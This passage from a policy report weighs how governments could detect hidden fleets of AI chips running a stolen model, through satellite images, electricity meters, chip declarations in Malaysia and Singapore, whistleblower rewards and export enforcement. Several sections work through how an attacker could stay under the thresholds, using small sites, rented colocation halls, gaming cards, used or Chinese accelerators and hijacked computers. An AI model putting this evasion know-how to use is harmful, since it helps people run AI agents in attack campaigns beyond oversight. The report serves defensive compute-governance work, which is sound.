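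Misidentifying cooling equipment can produce much larger errors. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

Even a correct power figure gives only a rough number of chips. For equipment whose overhead it doesn't know, Epoch assumes that a site needs 1.74 watts of IT power for each watt the chips draw. At that ratio, 100 MW of IT power would supply about 57,000 B200s, at 1,000 watts each, or 82,000 H100s, at 700 watts each. If the power estimate were off by up to a factor of 1.4, the number of B200s could be anywhere from 41,000 to 80,000. Epoch narrows down the type of chip from the site owner's known purchases, but an attacker's front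 company would have none.

### How small a site these methods can find

The Federation of American Scientists limited its study mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller data centres may occupy ordinary commercial buildings. Epoch warns that its database may be missing many sites below 100 MW. As of 6 November 2026, it estimated that the database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 78 percent. Epoch deliberately concentrates on large, recent sites and knows the American ones best, so this figure is not a detection rate. Still, much of the world's lawful capacity may be missing from the best public database, even though little effort goes into hiding it.

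Governments can set lower thresholds if they make operators report their sites. On 7 October 2026 Singapore passed a law that will require a licence for any data centre with at least 3 MW of IT load. CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* compares that load to the demand of a major suburban mall. Operators of shared data centres of at least 10 MW will need another licence. The law is meant to improve energy efficiency and resilience, so the licences do not check what the computers do.

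The table compares these sizes with an attacker's possible fleets.

| Site or threshold | Power |
|---|---|
| One server of eight H200s | 0.011–0.014 MW |
| 750 H100s | 1.1–1.3 MW |
| Singapore's energy-efficiency licence | 3 MW of IT load |
| Singapore's security licence | 10 MW of IT load |
| 10,000 H100s | 14–17 MW |
| Smallest sites the Federation of American Scientists concentrated on | 50–100 MW |
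| Size below which Epoch may be missing many sites | 100 MW |

An attacker with 750 H100s would need a site roughly 40 to 90 times smaller than those in the satellite study. A site for 10,000 H100s would still fall well below the study's range. The attacker also would not need to build anything, because 750 H100s would take up only about an eighth of an existing 10 MW data centre.

Many data centres are that large. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that about 500 worldwide had a capacity above 10 MW, a figure that is probably too low now. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reports that Singapore has about 70 data centres with a total capacity of more than 1.6 GW, and that about two-thirds of them cross either the 10 MW threshold or one based on revenue. If most of those qualify by size, Singapore alone has nearly a tenth as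 many as the 2023 estimate for the whole world.

Electricity meters can in principle cover much smaller sites than satellites can, since every lawful connection has one, but it is hard to tell which readings are suspicious. Illegal cryptocurrency mining is a useful comparison, because miners also run rows of machines day and night in ordinary buildings. Many of them steal their electricity by bypassing the meter. A utility can look for this theft by comparing the power it sends down a line with the total on its customers' meters. An attacker who pays the bill creates no such difference. The utility would see only a high, steady load, much like that of a cold store or a lawful server room.

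### Whether to track chips or data centres

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because a state could split a training run among sites too small to find. They have in mind sites with 5,000 H100s. Each would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal the site. AI chips don't look unusual either. The newest ones may need liquid cooling, but a state could probably disguise the equipment or use chips that air can cool.

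A state might not need the public grid to power these sites. The US Navy, for example, has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Searching by power also gets harder every year because chips are becoming more efficient, by about 1.6 times a year on the estimate Scher and Thiergart use. At that rate, the computing capacity of 750 H100s would need only about 0.3 MW after three years, instead of 1.2 MW.

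Searching for data centres would also turn up a lot of computing unrelated to AI. In 2024 more than 80 percent of data-centre power went to other uses, though that share has presumably fallen since. Some of the sites run classified government networks, which a state may refuse to open to foreign inspectors. There are fewer AI chip factories to monitor, and Scher and Thiergart put the number below 20.

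Their case is even stronger for an attacker who only wants to run a model. They worry that a state could hide 5,000 chips at a time. A fleet of 750 is less than a sixth of that and needs no fast links between sites.

Tracking chips is not enough to find them, because production records show that a chip exists but not where it went. If 10,000 chips disappeared from an owner's books, power records and satellite images could help investigators decide where to search. Large sites also take years to build, while chips can change hands in days, so watching construction may give earlier warning of a big state programme.

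Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, with more emphasis on chips. For regulation within one country, they think monitoring data centres may be enough, since companies there are less likely to resist than a hostile state. A government looking for a criminal group would probably learn more by asking data centres about their tenants than by examining images of their roofs.

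### Checking declared chips against the meter

Electricity data is more useful when an owner has already declared its chips, because an authority can then calculate how much power they should use:

expected IT load = declared chips × rated power × server and network overhead

Suppose 50,000 declared chips are absent, about as many as the press reported missing from Megaspeed's sites, and assume that 45,000 are B200s and 5,000 are H200s. The chips alone would draw up to 48.5 MW. Multiplying by Epoch's overhead of 1.74 gives about 84 MW missing from the servers' meters. The gap at the main meter would be about 110 MW, because a whole site typically uses about 1.3 times its IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Malaysia's data centres used a total of 710 MW in 2025, according to CNA's *Peninsular Malaysia power use seen up 4.9% in 2027* (2026), so a gap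 of this size would be hard to overlook even in national figures.

Smaller gaps are much harder to interpret, because an honest operator can use less power than expected for several reasons. The chips may not be running at full power, and an authority may not know which servers they are in. An eight-chip H100 server needs about 2.1 watts of IT power per watt of chip power, including networking, while Epoch's figure of 1.74 is based on Nvidia's GB200 racks. Cooling also varies between sites. New chips may wait months to be installed, and Epoch assumes a delay of one quarter.

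The next table shows how large these errors could be for an operator that has 50,000 B200s and has lost none. The authority assumes that every chip is installed and running at full power, that the overhead is 2.1, and that the whole site uses 1.4 times its IT power.

| What is really happening | Chips that would wrongly seem missing |
|---|---|
| The equipment averages 70 percent of full power | 15,000 |
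| The server and network overhead is 1.74 | 8,600 |
| The whole site uses 1.2 times its IT power | 7,100 |
| The operator doubles its stock each year and installs chips three months after buying them | 8,000 |
| All of these together | 29,000 |

The authority could remove much of this error by asking for the server models, a separate meter for the cooling system and a list of chips in storage. It could also use the year's highest power reading instead of the average, since the chips are most likely to be near full power then. How heavily the chips are used is harder to check, because that information comes from the operator's own logs.

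Weather is another source of error in readings from the main meter. The Straits Times' *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026) reports that data centres used a record 9.3 percent of Malaysia's electricity in the second week of August 2026, compared with an average of 7 percent for the year. The head of the country's Energy Commission blamed extra cooling in the hot weather. Some of the increase was probably new capacity, since data centres' use had risen by 75 percent between 2024 and 2025, but an official with only the total could not tell how much came from each.

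Like a material balance, this check suits the China cases but can't expose an attacker who runs declared chips at their declared address. An attacker who instead hid 750 chips inside someone else's 100 MW site would add about 1 percent to its load, far less than the errors in the table.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia plans to collect the figures needed for this kind of check. On 12 November 2026 Johari Abdul Ghani, the minister for investment, trade and industry, said that a new law would make data centres report their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. He explained that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then sent them abroad. Operators would also have to disclose their sites' locations and their largest cloud customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*.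 By then the government had approved 117 data-centre projects, and 55 were operating.

The ministry later narrowed the plan. In a written reply that appears in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), Johari said that operators would have to declare only GPUs under US export controls. This makes the power figures less useful, because a site's meter also records electricity used by ordinary servers and GPUs that don't have to be declared. If a site with 20 MW of other equipment lost 5 MW worth of controlled chips, an official who didn't know about the other equipment would still see enough power use to account for all the declared chips. Separate meters for the halls with controlled chips would solve this, as would a declaration of everything else on the site.

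Johari has not said whether operators must report the models and serial numbers of their GPUs, or whether officials will inspect the sites. Without knowing the GPU models, an official can't tell whether 10,000 GPUs should draw 7 MW or 10 MW, not counting the rest of the server. The Digital Ministry is drafting the bill and expects it to reach Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it. The trade ministry was still waiting for Washington to clarify the November 2026 rule on remote access.

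The ministry also knows little about who uses the chips. In November, it had no details of the operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable, because operators had never had to provide such details and most had promised their clients confidentiality. He thought the problem applied particularly to colocation operators. An attacker's servers could therefore be in a rented hall whose owner has correctly reported the number of chips and the electricity they use.

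A rough check of power use could tell officials which of the 55 sites to audit first, and a site with tens of thousands of missing chips ought to be near the top of the list. If they want an exact count, Tom's Hardware is right that power use alone is not enough, for most of the reasons in the table above, and that they would need physical audits or a way to track individual processors.

A related policy may make electricity records more informative. The minister told Parliament in October that operators will have to pay for capacity they reserve but don't use, according to The Star's *Data centres must pay for unused power allocations, says Johari* (2026). A data centre that reserves 100 MW and uses 50 MW will pay for the other 50 MW too. The government's main aim is to free up grid capacity, but the charge would also make it more expensive to keep up the appearance of a large data centre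 after its chips have left the country. An attacker with a megawatt of working servers would pay nothing extra.

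## Hardware that escapes the count

Meters, inspections and location checks all start from hardware that an owner has declared or a supplier has a record of selling. An attacker could avoid them by using gaming cards, used accelerators, chips made outside US control or other people's computers.

### Consumer graphics cards

The most powerful gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on an H100. The hardware vendor Corespan puts the card's memory speed at 1.79 TB a second, about half the H100's 3.35. Knoop and Holtmann (2026) report in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* that the card costs $2,000, compared with $25,000 or more for an H100, and that ordinary shops stock it.

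Nvidia doesn't publish how many GPUs it has sold. It claims "hundreds of millions" are in use, but that total covers every model, and most are probably too old or too small to matter for frontier-scale inference.

Test results vary on how much slower the RTX 5090 is than an H100. Corespan found the H100 about 3.2 times as fast on a 32-billion-parameter model, though the H100 ran more highly tuned software. *ZipServ* (2026) timed one core calculation, which took 53 to 126 percent longer on an RTX 5090 than on an H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

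Memory limits consumer hardware more than processing speed does. In tests for *Silicon Showdown* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter model produced 76 tokens a second when its weights were compressed enough to fit on one RTX 5090. With more accurate 4-bit weights, about a quarter of the model had to be held in the computer's main memory, and the speed fell to between 2 and 4 tokens a second. Apple's M3 Ultra, whose graphics processor shares the computer's main memory, ran 4-bit models of this size at 13 to 49 tokens a second. A trillion-parameter model needs 16 RTX 5090s just to hold its weights at 4 bits, or 32 at 8 bits.

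### Matching an eight-chip server

It takes 20 RTX 5090s to match the 640 GB of memory in a server with eight H100s, and 36 to match the 1,128 GB in one with eight H200s. The number needed to match throughput depends on whether the model fits on one card.

The best evidence comes from the RTX PRO 6000, a related workstation card with 96 GB of memory that costs about $10,000. *RTX PRO 6000 vs Datacenter GPUs* (Trifonov, 2025) compared it with datacenter accelerators on three AI models. On the smallest model, which fits on one card, the RTX PRO 6000 slightly outperformed an H100. On a model spread over four chips, the H100s were 31 percent faster. On a model that needed all eight chips, the H100s were nearly three times as fast as the RTX PRO 6000s, and H200s were almost four times as fast. Trifonov published the test for a company that rents out the RTX PRO 6000, so he had no obvious reason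 to exaggerate its weakness.

The slow links between the cards explain much of that gap. When several chips share a model in the usual way, each computes part of every step, and they must combine their results before the next one. A chip in one of Nvidia's GB300 racks can send 900 GB a second to the others. An RTX 5090 has to use the server's general-purpose connection, which carries 64 GB a second at most. *Puro-2B* (2026) measured only 14.75 GB a second when eight of the cards, as sold, combined their results, because the data had to pass through the server's ordinary memory. The links may not explain the whole gap, since the H100 also has faster memory.

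VRLA Tech, a computer vendor, lists the RTX PRO 6000 as 1.8 times as fast as the RTX 5090. Combining this ratio with Trifonov's results gives the rough throughput figures below. The upper figure, 26, comes from Corespan's ratio.

| What the gaming cards must match | RTX 5090s needed |
|---|---|
| Memory of eight H100s | 20 |
| Memory of eight H200s | 36 |
| Throughput of eight H100s on a model that fits on one card | 14–26 |
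| Throughput of eight H100s on a model spread over all eight | about 44 |
| Throughput of eight H200s on the same model | about 59 |

The last two figures could be too low, because a large model has to be spread over more RTX 5090s than RTX PRO 6000s, or too high, because better software recovers some of the loss. *PipeMax* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave each card its own section of the model, so the cards exchanged much less data. This raised throughput by up to 2.45 times over the usual method. Trifonov had tried a simpler version of the idea and found it slower.

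If Zhang and colleagues' best result held for larger models, 20 cards might be enough to match eight H100s, and memory would be the limit. But they tested models of up to about 70 billion parameters on RTX 5090s, and only on work where nobody waits for an answer, which would suit a patient attacker better than one racing a defender.

### Whether anyone would notice the cards

Aarne and Petrie think an international agreement on AI chips could probably exempt gaming cards. They argue that too few exist for anyone to stockpile them on a large scale, and that buying a large share of the supply would attract attention. They also expect intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors to notice a state or big company that tried to stockpile them. If more checks were needed, officials could ask distributors to document that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary consumers.

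This argument is convincing for a project the size of a frontier training run, but less so for an attacker. Replacing 750 H100s would take about 4,100 RTX 5090s, which would be 0.4 percent of the supply if Nvidia had sold a million. A distributor would probably remember a single order for 4,100 cards, but has no duty to report it.

The cards would also use more electricity. Each is rated at 575 watts, so 4,100 would draw about 2.4 MW before cooling, compared with roughly 0.5 MW for the H100s. A utility would see the load but wouldn't know what caused it.

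### Used and retired accelerators

A second-hand H100 has the same memory as a new one and should run at the same speed until it fails. The older A100 is slower but still useful. In a single test by the computing company Hivenet, it performed about as well as an RTX 5090. The A100 also has up to 80 GB of memory and fast links to other GPUs in the server, so a server of eight can hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits.

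No reliable count of the second-hand market seems to exist. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) mentions that US data centres are already decommissioning H200s, but gives no numbers. This would be early, since Nvidia only began shipping the H200 in 2024.

The supply of used chips will certainly grow. Most of the four to five million H100s and H200s in Epoch's estimate will probably leave their first owners by about 2030. If 1 percent of the total went to unrecorded buyers, that would be 40,000 to 50,000 chips, enough for more than 50 fleets of 750 chips each.

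Used chips have no warranty and fail more often as they age, and the largest new models no longer fit on a server of eight H100s. But an attacker running separate copies of a smaller model could still use older chips, with some inconvenience.

The first owner has the most useful record. A large cloud company knows the serial numbers of the hardware it removed and which broker took it, but there may be no record of where it went next. Scher and colleagues would close this gap by treating broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Their draft treaty also bans reselling parts without permission.

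The same draft limits memory as well as computing power. Outside a monitored site, a group of chips could have no more than 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s. Two servers with eight H200s each would be within the computing power limit, but they would have to move to a monitored site because they have 2,256 GB of memory. One such server could stay outside, as could 40 RTX 5090s if their computing power was also below the limit.

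### Chips made in China

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips supply as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of what Epoch expects from Nvidia. Its estimate has three parts:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
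| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 96 GB | 4 TB/s |

Other figures differ partly because they count different things. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies, or 800,000 chips at two dies per chip. The Wall Street Journal's figure of 1.5 million chips matches Epoch's. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon, one of Huawei's domestic competitors, was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, though it needed scarce factory capacity and memory to make them.

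By Epoch's figures, the average Ascend chip is equivalent to 0.59 of an H100. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek researchers similarly put the 910C at 60 percent of an H100.

The chips look better for inference than this suggests, because generating text depends heavily on memory speed. Measured by memory speed, the 2026 chips together equal about 1.15 million H100s. Eight 950PRs also have 1,024 GB of memory, just enough for a trillion parameters at 8 bits, which eight H100s can't hold. Huawei's less mature software reduces the advantage. Epoch reports that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers, but running a finished model is easier.

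Huawei's production of Ascend processors depends mainly on high-bandwidth memory. In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese foundry SMIC to have enough capacity to make the processors. SMIC is still slow, though. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that it takes eight months to get from starting a wafer to finishing an Ascend, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC. Epoch expects Huawei's stock of foreign memory to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei could still make about a million H100 equivalents a year by 2028.

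That would be roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output, a share that matters a great deal in a race to train the best model, but the absolute number matters more for a state that wants to run a stolen one. Huawei's 2026 output alone would equal more than 1,100 fleets of 750 H100s, so the Chinese government could reserve one such fleet for its intelligence services by diverting less than 0.1 percent of that output. The chips would never cross a border or appear in a foreign seller's accounts or a foreign registry.

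Foreign component makers' records could help outsiders estimate total production, since a teardown that Epoch cites found TSMC processors and South Korean memory in a 910C. Those records couldn't show where any one chip went, and they will become less useful as China makes more of the parts itself. Outsiders would then depend on intelligence sources and on finding the site.

A state without its own chip industry would have to buy from China, where AI companies are already short of computing power, or from the supply chain that the United States monitors.

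### Hijacked computers

An intruder who hijacks other people's computers leaves no purchase record. Nobody seems to have published a count of hijacked machines with powerful graphics cards. Each machine would have at most the memory and speed of the gaming cards above, and usually much less.

*Agora* (2026) describes a project in which 330 volunteers, most of them using consumer gaming cards, trained a model over the internet in 40 days. But the model had only 8.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Mistral Large 4, and the volunteers wanted the project to succeed.

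Running a trillion-parameter model this way would require at least 16 machines with RTX 5090s, each holding part of the model, and every token would have to pass through all of them. If each hop took 20 milliseconds, the chain would produce about three tokens a second for each conversation. A typical agent's reply of 413 tokens would take more than two minutes. The chain could work on several conversations at once, which would raise its total output, but each agent would still be slow.

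Slow connections also rule out some of the usual remedies. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) examines a common technique in which a small model predicts the next several tokens and a large one checks them. Over the internet, sending the predicted tokens took so long that the technique reduced throughput.

Hijacked machines are unreliable too. If each had a 2 percent chance of going offline in any hour, a chain of 16 would have a 28 percent chance of breaking in that hour. Owners might also notice the heat, the noise or the higher electricity bill. An RTX 5090 running at full power all month uses about 410 kWh, which costs around $50 at 12 cents per kWh.

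Breaking into a company or university that already owns accelerator servers would give an attacker far more capacity, because the fast links are already in place. A registry would still correctly show every chip at its declared address. Only the owner's records could reveal the intrusion, for example by showing that chips were busy when no employee had scheduled work. An owner that runs its servers near full capacity would probably notice sooner than one with idle machines.

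### Whether the gaps make monitoring futile

One view is that an attacker who can't buy accelerators will use other hardware. Tang and Tran lend this some support by warning that restricting access may get harder as hardware and open models spread. The opposing view is that substitutes are slow, scarce or awkward enough for monitoring to delay attackers and raise their costs. Aarne and Petrie add that rules need not stop every small user, because those with the most computing power will have better models and can use them for defence.

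The prices of the chips alone give the second view only partial support.

| Replacement for 750 new H100s | Number of chips | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| New H100s from a distributor | 750 | $19 million |
| Smuggled H100s at Chinese resale prices | 750 | $28–38 million |
| Huawei Ascend 950DTs, at Epoch's assumed $20,000 | about 1,500 | $30 million |
| RTX PRO 6000s | about 2,250 | $23 million |
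| RTX 5090s | about 4,100 | $8 million |

Smuggled and Chinese chips cost more, but gaming cards cost less than half as much as new H100s. The gaming cards need about 520 eight-card machines instead of 94, more than four times the electricity for the chips, and more staff to run them. These extra costs could offset much of the saving. Chinese buyers pay high prices for smuggled accelerators, which suggests that they don't see gaming cards as an equal substitute. But many of them wanted the chips for training, which slow links hamper more than inference.

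The argument that monitoring is futile is fairly strong for a small campaign. In the earlier comparison, a hundred agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro needed 56 H200s. Replacing those would take roughly 400 RTX 5090s, which would cost about $830,000 and draw less than 0.25 MW. A state could easily afford this, and a successful extortion gang might manage it. Scher and colleagues think groups of fewer than 100 AI chips may already be quite difficult to find.

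It is much weaker for a large fleet. Matching 10,000 H100s would take about 55,000 gaming cards, which would draw about 32 MW before cooling, compared with 7 MW for the H100s. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 AI chips to be relatively easy to find, and a site with 55,000 gaming cards would need several times as much power. Even if better software halved the number of cards, someone would still have to buy, house and repair more than 25,000 of them. Nobody has measured how long that would take, so the claim that monitoring causes long delays is plausible but untested.

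China's government is the clearest exception for models of any size, because it can use domestic chips. Whether anyone else can escape the count depends on the model they need. The weights of the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would fit on nine RTX 5090s, which cost $18,000. An attacker satisfied with that model could buy the cards in an ordinary shop, and no plausible limit on accelerator sales would stop the purchase.

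## Combining weak signals and acting on them

Monitoring rarely produces proof, even where it covers an attacker's hardware. An odd order, a missed location check or a high electricity bill usually has an innocent explanation, so investigators have to decide which of these signals to pursue.

### Why one signal is rarely enough

Suppose a country has 10,000 sites with AI chips, and attackers or smugglers run 5 of them. Officials compare each site's electricity use with the chips its owner has declared. Suppose this check catches 80 percent of the illicit sites and wrongly flags 1 percent of the lawful ones, which is probably more accurate than a real check would be.

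illicit sites flagged = 5 × 0.80 = 4

lawful sites flagged = 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Fewer than 4 percent of the flagged sites are illicit, because lawful sites outnumber illicit ones by about 2,000 to 1.

Officials then check the 104 flagged sites against customs records. If the customs test is as accurate as the power test and the two tests' errors are independent, it flags about 3 of the 4 illicit sites and 1 of the 100 lawful ones. About three-quarters of the sites flagged by both tests are therefore illicit, but officials now miss almost two of the five illicit sites instead of one.

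| Sites that officials follow up | Illicit sites (of 5) | Lawful sites |
|---|---|---|
| Those that fail the power test | 4 | 100 |
| Those that fail both tests | 3.2 | 1 |
| Those that fail either test | 4.8 | 199 |
| Those that fail both tests, if half of the power test's false alarms recur | 3.2 | about 50 |

The results also depend on how many illicit sites there are. If attackers and smugglers ran 50 of the 10,000 sites, 29 percent of the power test's alarms would be correct. It therefore helps to start with a group in which illicit sites are more common, such as sites run by new companies with unfamiliar funders.

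### When two checks share a source

Combining two tests helps much less if both give wrong results in the same cases. Suppose officials compare an operator's declared chips with its own electricity report and its own list of serial numbers. An honest operator that forgot to record a delivery could fail both tests, while a dishonest one passes both if it makes all three documents agree. Another document from the operator wouldn't help officials catch the deception.

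Something similar may have happened with Megaspeed. The Business Times' *Jensen Huang is gone. Nvidia’s controls still need explaining* reports that Nvidia told US officials its inspections had found the hardware where it should be. Bloomberg compared Nvidia's count with trade records and found that the count left out about 50,000 chips sold through a hardware partner. If Nvidia was working from an incomplete list, inspecting the same sites again would have produced the same result. Nvidia later said it had located more equipment in other warehouses but did not say how much, so part of the gap may have been a false alarm.

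Customs records were useful here because neither Nvidia nor Megaspeed had compiled the totals. The records aren't fully independent, since importers fill in the forms, but an importer who understates a shipment to customs risks being contradicted by the seller's invoice.

### How layered schemes divide the work

Researchers who design checks for international AI agreements try to build in this independence. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three based on technology and three on people, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself. The layers are meant to confirm that declared computing follows the rules and that nobody is running undeclared computing, including in hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips.

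An attacker's fleet falls under the second goal. The table applies the six layers to it.

| Layer | Use against hidden hardware |
|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Limited to chips whose owners can't disable the features or keep them offline |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Little, because inspectors must first reach the machines |
| Sensors that measure power and other physical signs | May reveal extra chips at a known site, but not an unknown site |
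| Whistleblower programmes | Direct, if someone who knows is willing to talk |
| Interviews with staff | Direct, if inspectors know whom to interview |
| National intelligence work | Direct, and possible without the owner's consent |

Satellite images and public information supplement these layers. Baker and colleagues consider them less robust.

The layers that rely on people are therefore the most useful for finding hidden hardware, and they are also closer to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until substantial further research is done, whereas whistleblower programmes need no new technology. But they say it is unclear how effective such programmes would be, because that depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A smuggling scheme that needs 100 warehouse workers for one audit is much more vulnerable to whistleblowers than a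 criminal group with three trusted technicians.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, divides verification methods by whether they need the other country's cooperation. Satellites and spies don't need it. They can show roughly what another country is doing, such as investing in chips or power, but reveal little about what its computers are doing. To check that, Harack and colleagues propose putting special verification hardware in data centres and running confidential tests in a data centre that both sides have checked and trust. They think a few years of serious work could make this possible.

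Such cooperation would help with a government that wants to prove it is keeping an agreement, but an attacker hasn't agreed to anything. If the attacker is a criminal group, the host government can at least inspect a suspicious building or question the staff. If the attacker is the host government itself, other states can rely only on their own intelligence, records held abroad and people willing to talk.

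### Paying people to report smuggling

The proposed Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay people who report violations of US export controls. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues in the paper *The Chip Security Act* (2025) that these rewards would be a cheap way to deter smuggling, and notes that they are modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for financial crime.

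The text the Senate passed (Congressional Record, 2026) would give the Commerce Department 120 days to set up a secure website for reports. People could report anonymously, including through a lawyer, though the department could require a name before paying a reward. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. An informant whose information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. For a $38 million fine, twice the value of 750 H100s, that would be $3.8 million to $11.4 million.

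To discourage false reports, the bill would allow rewards only for information submitted under penalty of perjury. It would also bar rewards for some people who learn of a violation through compliance or audit work, unless they had reported it internally at least 120 days earlier or had good reason to think the company was obstructing an investigation. A compliance employee who believed that colleagues had arranged for an auditor friendly to the company might qualify for the obstruction exception.

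The programme is meant to reward information that leads to fines or the seizure of property, but the bill bases each reward only on fines, which matters for small cases. If agents seized $20 million worth of chips from a shell company with an empty bank account, the informant might get nothing. The employment protections rely on lawsuits in US courts, which may be little help to a warehouse worker in Malaysia whose employer has no American business.

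The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 May 2026. A House committee had approved a companion bill 43 to 1 on 22 April, the latest action listed for that bill in FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Eastland names three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach to the annual defence bill, but not this one. Unless the House passes it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

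Even if the act became law, it would reward only reports of export violations. An employee who discovered that a Romanian company was running a stolen model on lawfully bought servers could still tell the police, but would not qualify for the reward.

### Who would follow up

The false alarms in the earlier example would create a staffing problem. If the power test flagged 104 new sites every month, officials would have to visit about 1,250 a year. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in the 2025 financial year, covering goods of every kind in 73 countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. The visits for this one imaginary country would equal about two-thirds of that total. Adding the customs test would cut them to about 50 a year.

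Export control officers, who work from US embassies and consulates, carried out 88 percent of those checks. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) put their number at 12, which comes to about 135 checks each a year. Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* (2025) criticized the use of a single officer to cover all of Southeast Asia.

That last claim may be out of date. BIS now has 25 officers abroad and has asked for more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. There seems to be no public breakdown by region, so Southeast Asia could have one officer or several. But there is clearly still a shortage. According to a June amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), one officer often covers several countries, and dozens of countries have none.

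BIS also has too few investigators. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that the bureau had more cases and leads than it could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. The government has requested $450 million for BIS in 2027, up from $235 million, including money for 290 more enforcement agents. Congress hadn't approved the increase by early December. Negotiators were discussing a short extension of existing funding into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. Such extensions usually keep spending at current levels.

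More staff wouldn't necessarily look for attackers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines each year. That is a good argument for hiring them, but a focus on fines favours cases against rich companies. A hidden fleet of 750 chips might do more harm than a careless exporter and lead to no fine.

### Records in different countries

Independent records usually have different owners, and in the chip cases those owners are often in different countries. The manufacturer has the serial numbers, the trading hub has the purchase declarations, and the destination has the import records. An investigator needs help from other governments to compare them.

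By Singapore's account, its police investigated Megaspeed for four months without knowing that the United States was investigating the company too. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) dates the start of Singapore's investigation to February 2025. US officials had opened their own inquiry in 2024, but Singapore says it learned of American interest in the company only on 24 June 2025, when BIS came to inspect.

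The servers had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, and the police needed information from Supermicro to find out whether they had then gone somewhere else. Unhappy with the company's cooperation, Singapore asked the US authorities for help on 7 July 2025. It has repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times since September 2025, and says it has received "limited information or assistance".

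US authorities have explained little. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* reports that when The Straits Times asked about the complaint, the FBI didn't respond and the Justice Department pointed to its announcement of the Supermicro charges. Prosecutors may have wanted to protect a criminal case they didn't make public until March 2026, but that wouldn't explain why Singapore was still waiting in November.

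The two governments are trying to set up a way to share information. The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, stressed that his country does not enforce American export controls. Its police can act only if someone has broken Singapore's law, for example by lying about who would use the servers. A hacking investigation might go more smoothly, because hacking is a crime in both countries.

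### Whether action can come in time

Past investigations have been slow. Agents took four months to stop a Hao Global shipment, prosecutors took 29 months to charge the Supermicro defendants, and the Megaspeed inquiry has led to no charges after two years.

By the earlier estimates, an attacker with about 750 H200s could run 1,400 agents, enough for 14 simultaneous campaigns the size of GTG-1002's. If each campaign took a month, the hardware could support 56 campaigns in four months, against nearly 1,700 organisations, and about 400 in 29 months. The attacker might not have enough people to direct them all, but even a single campaign would end before most of these investigations had properly begun.

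Officials have the most time to act before the chips start running, which Epoch AI assumes happens about three months after the sale. An odd payment or a missing lease can alert a seller before or during those three months, while power readings and missed check-ins come only after delivery.

Officials need less proof for a mild response than for a severe one. If 4 percent of flagged sites are illicit, it is reasonable to send a letter asking the owner for an electricity contract, but not to send the police to raid the site. If three-quarters are illicit, an unannounced inspection is easier to justify. A seller can hold an order for a week on fairly weak evidence, because releasing it undoes most of the damage if the buyer turns out to be honest.

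A hold works only if every supplier observes it. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but the company imported at least 17,544 GB300 processors that November, according to Malaysian trade data reported by The Business Times. Megaspeed may have ordered them before the ban or bought them from a partner that already had them in stock. An attacker with access to that many GB300s would have far more computing power than any campaign described so far needed.

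### Deterrence

Monitoring can also deter attackers it never finds, or their suppliers. Even slow investigations can have this effect. A freight company may refuse a suspicious shipment because prosecutors charged another company over a similar shipment two years after it took place.

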